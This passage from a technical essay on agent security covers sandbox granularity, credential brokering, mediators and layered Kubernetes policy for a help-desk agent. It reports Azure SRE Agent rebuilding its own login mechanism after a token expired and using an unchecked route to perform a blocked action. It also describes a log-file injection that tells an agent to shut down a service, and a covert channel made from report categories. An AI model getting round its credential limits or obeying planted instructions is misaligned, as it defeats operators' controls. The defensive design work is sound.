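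Flowsh makes this decision before each request but checks file changes after the command finishes. It can discard a file change but can't recall a message that has been sent. Even a request that only fetches a web page counts as sending, because the server can keep whatever is in the address.

### One sandbox or several

A mediator has less to do if most tools have no network access, which depends on how the developer divides the agent into sandboxes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, calls this granularity the key design question for sandboxing. The developer could use one sandbox for each skill, one for a whole session, or one for each level of trust.

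One sandbox around the help-desk agent has to permit everything that any of its tools needs:

S_agent ⊇ S_read ∪ S_save ∪ S_post.

`save_note` then runs with permission to contact the reporting service, and `post_report` with permission to read every ticket. Different rules in the entry-point check don't change these permissions. Grida's *Execution authority*, a design document for an agent host, states, "Logical labels inside one process are not isolation." With separate sandboxes, each tool gets only its own permissions.

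The larger sandbox has the advantage of leaving less outside it. Pirch and colleagues warn that a sandboxed skill isn't confined if it can reach a helper tool that runs without a sandbox. They find that NemoClaw avoids most of this risk by putting the whole agent inside the sandbox. A developer can get both benefits by placing narrower sandboxes for the tools inside a wider one for the agent.

Separate limits also have to be enforced for each tool individually. Grida points out that a sandboxing library with a single global network policy can't give different permissions to two programs running at the same time. If one is allowed to connect to a new server, the other is too. Grida requires the host to give each program its own fixed set of permissions, and not to offer the program at all on a computer that can't enforce them.

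The most fine-grained approach runs every call in a fresh sandbox, so that nothing a tool leaves in memory can affect the next call. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tested this on several common MCP servers. All 780 test calls succeeded and gave the same output as before, except for clock times. The median delay rose from 1.4 to 49.7 milliseconds for a simple time conversion and from 18.4 to 110.3 milliseconds for fetching a web page. Keeping a pool of copies ready reduced these delays to 15.6 and 73.3 milliseconds. The added delay would matter little to an agent that waits a second or more for its model, but it would add up in a task with thousands of small calls. One server needed an exception to the strict file rules before it would start, so this kind of isolation takes some per-tool adjustment.

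### Letting a tool use a credential without having it

Separate sandboxes limit which tools can reach the API key, but `post_report` and its libraries still have it. Credential brokering keeps the key from them too, because a trusted component holds it and adds it to approved requests after they leave the sandbox.

An early test of Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, shows why this is useful. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal, reports that the agent's GitHub access token expired during the test. The agent read its own source code, figured out how the login procedure worked, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the new tokens in its files. Nobody had attacked the agent, but it could rebuild the mechanism that was supposed to limit it because its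 control software was on the same machine as the code it wrote.

Microsoft moved the agent's tools and the code that the model writes into a microVM, away from the control software. Programs inside still ask for credentials in the usual way, but the answer is different:

1. A program such as the version-control tool Git asks for a credential to upload some code.
2. It receives a handle, a meaningless string that is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use.
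3. It sends its request with the handle in place of the credential.
4. A proxy outside the microVM checks that the request matches all four limits.
5. If it does, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

A library that steals the handle cannot use it elsewhere. The proxy also rejects the handle if the request goes to a different repository on the same site, so the restriction is narrower than approving a host. According to Microsoft's documentation, each tool call runs in a new process with its own environment variables, which stops one call from reading another's. The processes still share one microVM, so the design combines one sandbox for the agent with a separate process for each call.

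The documentation is less clear about who holds the token. In one passage, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. In another, the proxy attaches tokens and tool code never handles them. Only the second arrangement keeps the credential out of the sandbox. The engineers describe network connections as denied by default, but Microsoft's page on network settings lists "Unrestricted" as the default mode. Anyone relying on the design would need to check how their own copy is set up.

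Brokering protects the credential but not the data a tool sends with it, so a permitted upload can still contain a customer's phone number. Secrets can also arrive as ordinary data. The agent once found a password in a customer's repository, repeated it in its report and stored it in long-term memory with a reminder that the password was off limits. Microsoft is testing a filter to remove such values before the model reads them. Mehta and Agarwal also report a recently closed gap that let the agent perform a blocked action through an execution route that skipped the check.

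Moving the policy along with the credentials gives it the same protection. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs on a different host from the agent and stores the rules, the users' keys and the brokered secrets. An agent fully controlled by an attacker can't rewrite its own rules or forge an approval, because it has no access to the rules or the keys. The gateway still applies application-level checks to roles, paths, web addresses and recipients, but the agent's code can't alter them.

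### Two checks on the same action

Kubernetes is a system that runs containers across many machines, and companies have begun to let agents operate it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a seven-layer design for such agents. The layers include identity, sandboxing, network limits and a gateway for tool calls. The design assumes that an attacker controls every choice the model makes.

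In one example, an attacker plants an instruction in a log file to shut down a company's checkout service by reducing its running copies to zero. If the model obeys, the request meets two separate rules:

1. The gateway compares the tool's arguments with its policy. The policy lets the agent change the number of copies but forbids zero.
2. If the gateway fails or the request goes around it, the Kubernetes server that receives all changes applies a rule of its own, which also forbids zero.

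The gateway can use more information than the server's rule, such as the user, the session and whether a person has approved the call. The server's rule covers every request that reaches the cluster, even one made with a stolen token. The agent has no direct network route to that server, and the sandboxes that run the model's code have no credentials or network access.

Duplicate rules only help if they cover the same requests. The sample rule for the server applies to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster, but in the full design the tool servers make the changes, and their accounts are in a different section. The design's list of components extends the rules to those accounts, but a developer who copied only the sample would wrongly believe that both checks worked, when only one did. Podala Narasimha recognises that so many policies can become inconsistent, and suggests switching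 off the upper layers in turn to test whether each lower one still prevents the harm.

The design also has drawbacks. Blocking the network by default breaks tools that look up documentation, and waiting for approval slows repairs. No one has yet measured how many attacks it stops or how much time it adds. The agent could still write a misleading summary or take a permitted action that turns out to be unwise.

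### The help desk in four layouts

The help-desk agent can now use any of four layouts. The first has only the entry-point check. The second keeps the check and puts the whole agent in one sandbox, which allows the ticket store, `/notes`, the reporting service and the company that provides the model. The third runs each tool in its own sandbox and gives the API key only to `post_report`. The fourth takes the key and the network away from `post_report` as well and adds a mediator:

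```
agent loop     connect: model provider only
read_ticket    read:    /tickets      connect: nothing
save_note      write:   /notes        connect: nothing
post_report    connect: mediator only

mediator, outside every sandbox
    holds:     the reporting service's API key
    accepts:   "billing", "delivery", "fault" or "other"
    sends to:  workspace "our-helpdesk" at reports.example.com
```

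Suppose an employee asks for a report on ticket 4127. The entry-point check confirms that the employee may post reports, and `post_report` passes the word "delivery" to the mediator. The mediator checks that it is one of the four permitted words, then writes a new request containing that word, the fixed workspace and the key. It doesn't forward anything else that `post_report` or its libraries may have added.

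In the table, "hidden connection" means that `notefmt`, the library inside `save_note`, contacts its maker. "Approved host misused" means that data goes to the wrong workspace on the reporting service, or that the service shouldn't receive the data at all.

| | Check only | One sandbox for the agent | One sandbox per tool | Per-tool sandboxes and mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden connection | Not stopped: the check has finished | Stopped: the maker's host isn't on the list | Stopped: `save_note` has no network | Stopped: `save_note` has no network |
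| Tampering with the check | Not stopped: tools share its memory | Not stopped: tools still share its memory | Stopped for tool code, which runs in other processes | Stopped for tool code, and the mediator's rules are separate too |
| Disclosure across calls | Not stopped: each call is permitted | Not stopped: the sandbox permits both effects | Not stopped: the model carries the text between tools | Mostly stopped: only four words can pass |
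| Approved host misused | Stopped only if the call's arguments show it | The same: every tool can reach the host | The same, but only `post_report` can reach the host | Mostly stopped: the mediator sets the workspace and limits the content |
| Added delay | About 0.1 ms or less for a short task | A few milliseconds at the start | From about 5 to 90 ms per call | The same, plus a short exchange with the mediator |
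| Lost function | None, if the rules are right | Hosts and folders not on the list | Objects that tools share in memory | Free-text reports |

The figure for the check comes from *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026). In its test, checking calls against a simple permission list added 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds to a file copy with one read and one write, which took about 2.3 milliseconds. The range for separate sandboxes runs from Sandlock's startup time to the time for the fresh copies in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. The mediator's own delay is probably small, because SoundGate, which is also a separate process that tools consult before acting, added about a millisecond.

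The second layout blocks the hidden connection, but its sandbox would still let `notefmt` send data to the reporting service, and any code in the process could use the API key to do so. The third layout's main improvement is that it closes this route for `save_note`.

Two cells in the last column are marked "mostly" because the model still chooses the category. That choice can carry two bits per report. A seven-digit phone number contains log₂ 10⁷, or about 23.3 bits, so 12 reports could carry one. The mediator should therefore also limit the number of reports. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

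None of the layouts protects the check from a library in the agent's own process, such as the one that contacts the model. In the fourth layout, that library could skip the check and request a report that the employee had no right to send. The mediator would still limit the library to its four words, but the library could send a ticket's text to the model provider, because the agent has to send text there to work. The Cowork incident involved a route of this kind, so the connection to the provider needs a proxy that accepts only the company's own credential.

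The mediator only controls requests that go through it. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) therefore requires the host in any such design to withhold every other credential and network route that would lead to the same effect. A mediator also creates a new problem, because if the connection fails after it has sent a report, the report may or may not have arrived. Majid says the mediator should record the result as unknown and not send the report again until it has evidence of what happened. The design accepts that some reports will never go out so that none are sent twice.

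If the contractor needs to know why parcels are late, four words aren't enough. The mediator could hold each free-text report until an employee approves it. Under Majid's rules, the approval covers only that exact text and destination, so changing one word requires a new decision. This allows summaries again, but with the weaknesses of human approval. A company could use categories for routine reports and reserve approval for the few that need an explanation.

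A developer doesn't have to apply the fourth layout to every tool. `read_ticket` and `save_note` need only a sandbox and the entry-point check, because neither has any reason to send data out. `post_report` still needs the check too, because the mediator receives a category but not the identity of the employee who made the request. If the application supplied that identity in a form the agent couldn't alter, the mediator could also apply the check's rule. The kernel still couldn't, because the rule is about employees and reports, which the kernel can't recognise.

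All four layouts also depend on software outside the tools. Sandboxed code can cause harm beyond the boundary if the kernel has a flaw or if a trusted program acts on files the code wrote.
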